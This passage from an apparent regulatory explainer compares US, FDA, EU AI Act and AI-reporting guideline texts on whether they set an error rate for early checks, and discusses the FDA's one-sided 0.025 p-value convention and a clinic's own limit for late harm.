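None of these texts fixes the chance of a false pass that an early check may have.

| Text | Force | Closest thing to an error rate |
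|---|---|---|
| US statute on accelerated approval | Binding | "Reasonably likely", without a number |
| FDA drafts on accelerated approval | Advice | None |
| FDA advice on data monitoring committees | Advice, though a committee is mandatory in emergency research without consent | A boundary that each trial chooses |
| US change control plans for devices | Binding once authorised, with advice on the format | Pass marks that the company proposes and the FDA reviews |
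| EU AI Act | Binding, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Thresholds that the company defines before testing |
| *DECIDE-AI*, *SPIRIT-AI* and *CONSORT-AI* | Advice, which some journals make a condition of publication | None |

In a trial of a drug's effectiveness, the FDA usually looks for a one-sided p-value below 0.025, which means that a useless drug would appear to work at most 2.5% of the time. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, the June 2026 draft discusses flexibility for results above that threshold and puts more weight on single trials with supporting evidence.

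The figure wouldn't solve the clinic's problem anyway, because a p-value doesn't account for late harm that the INR readings fail to predict. The clinic has to set and defend its own limit for that risk, as it did when it allowed one point for late harm.
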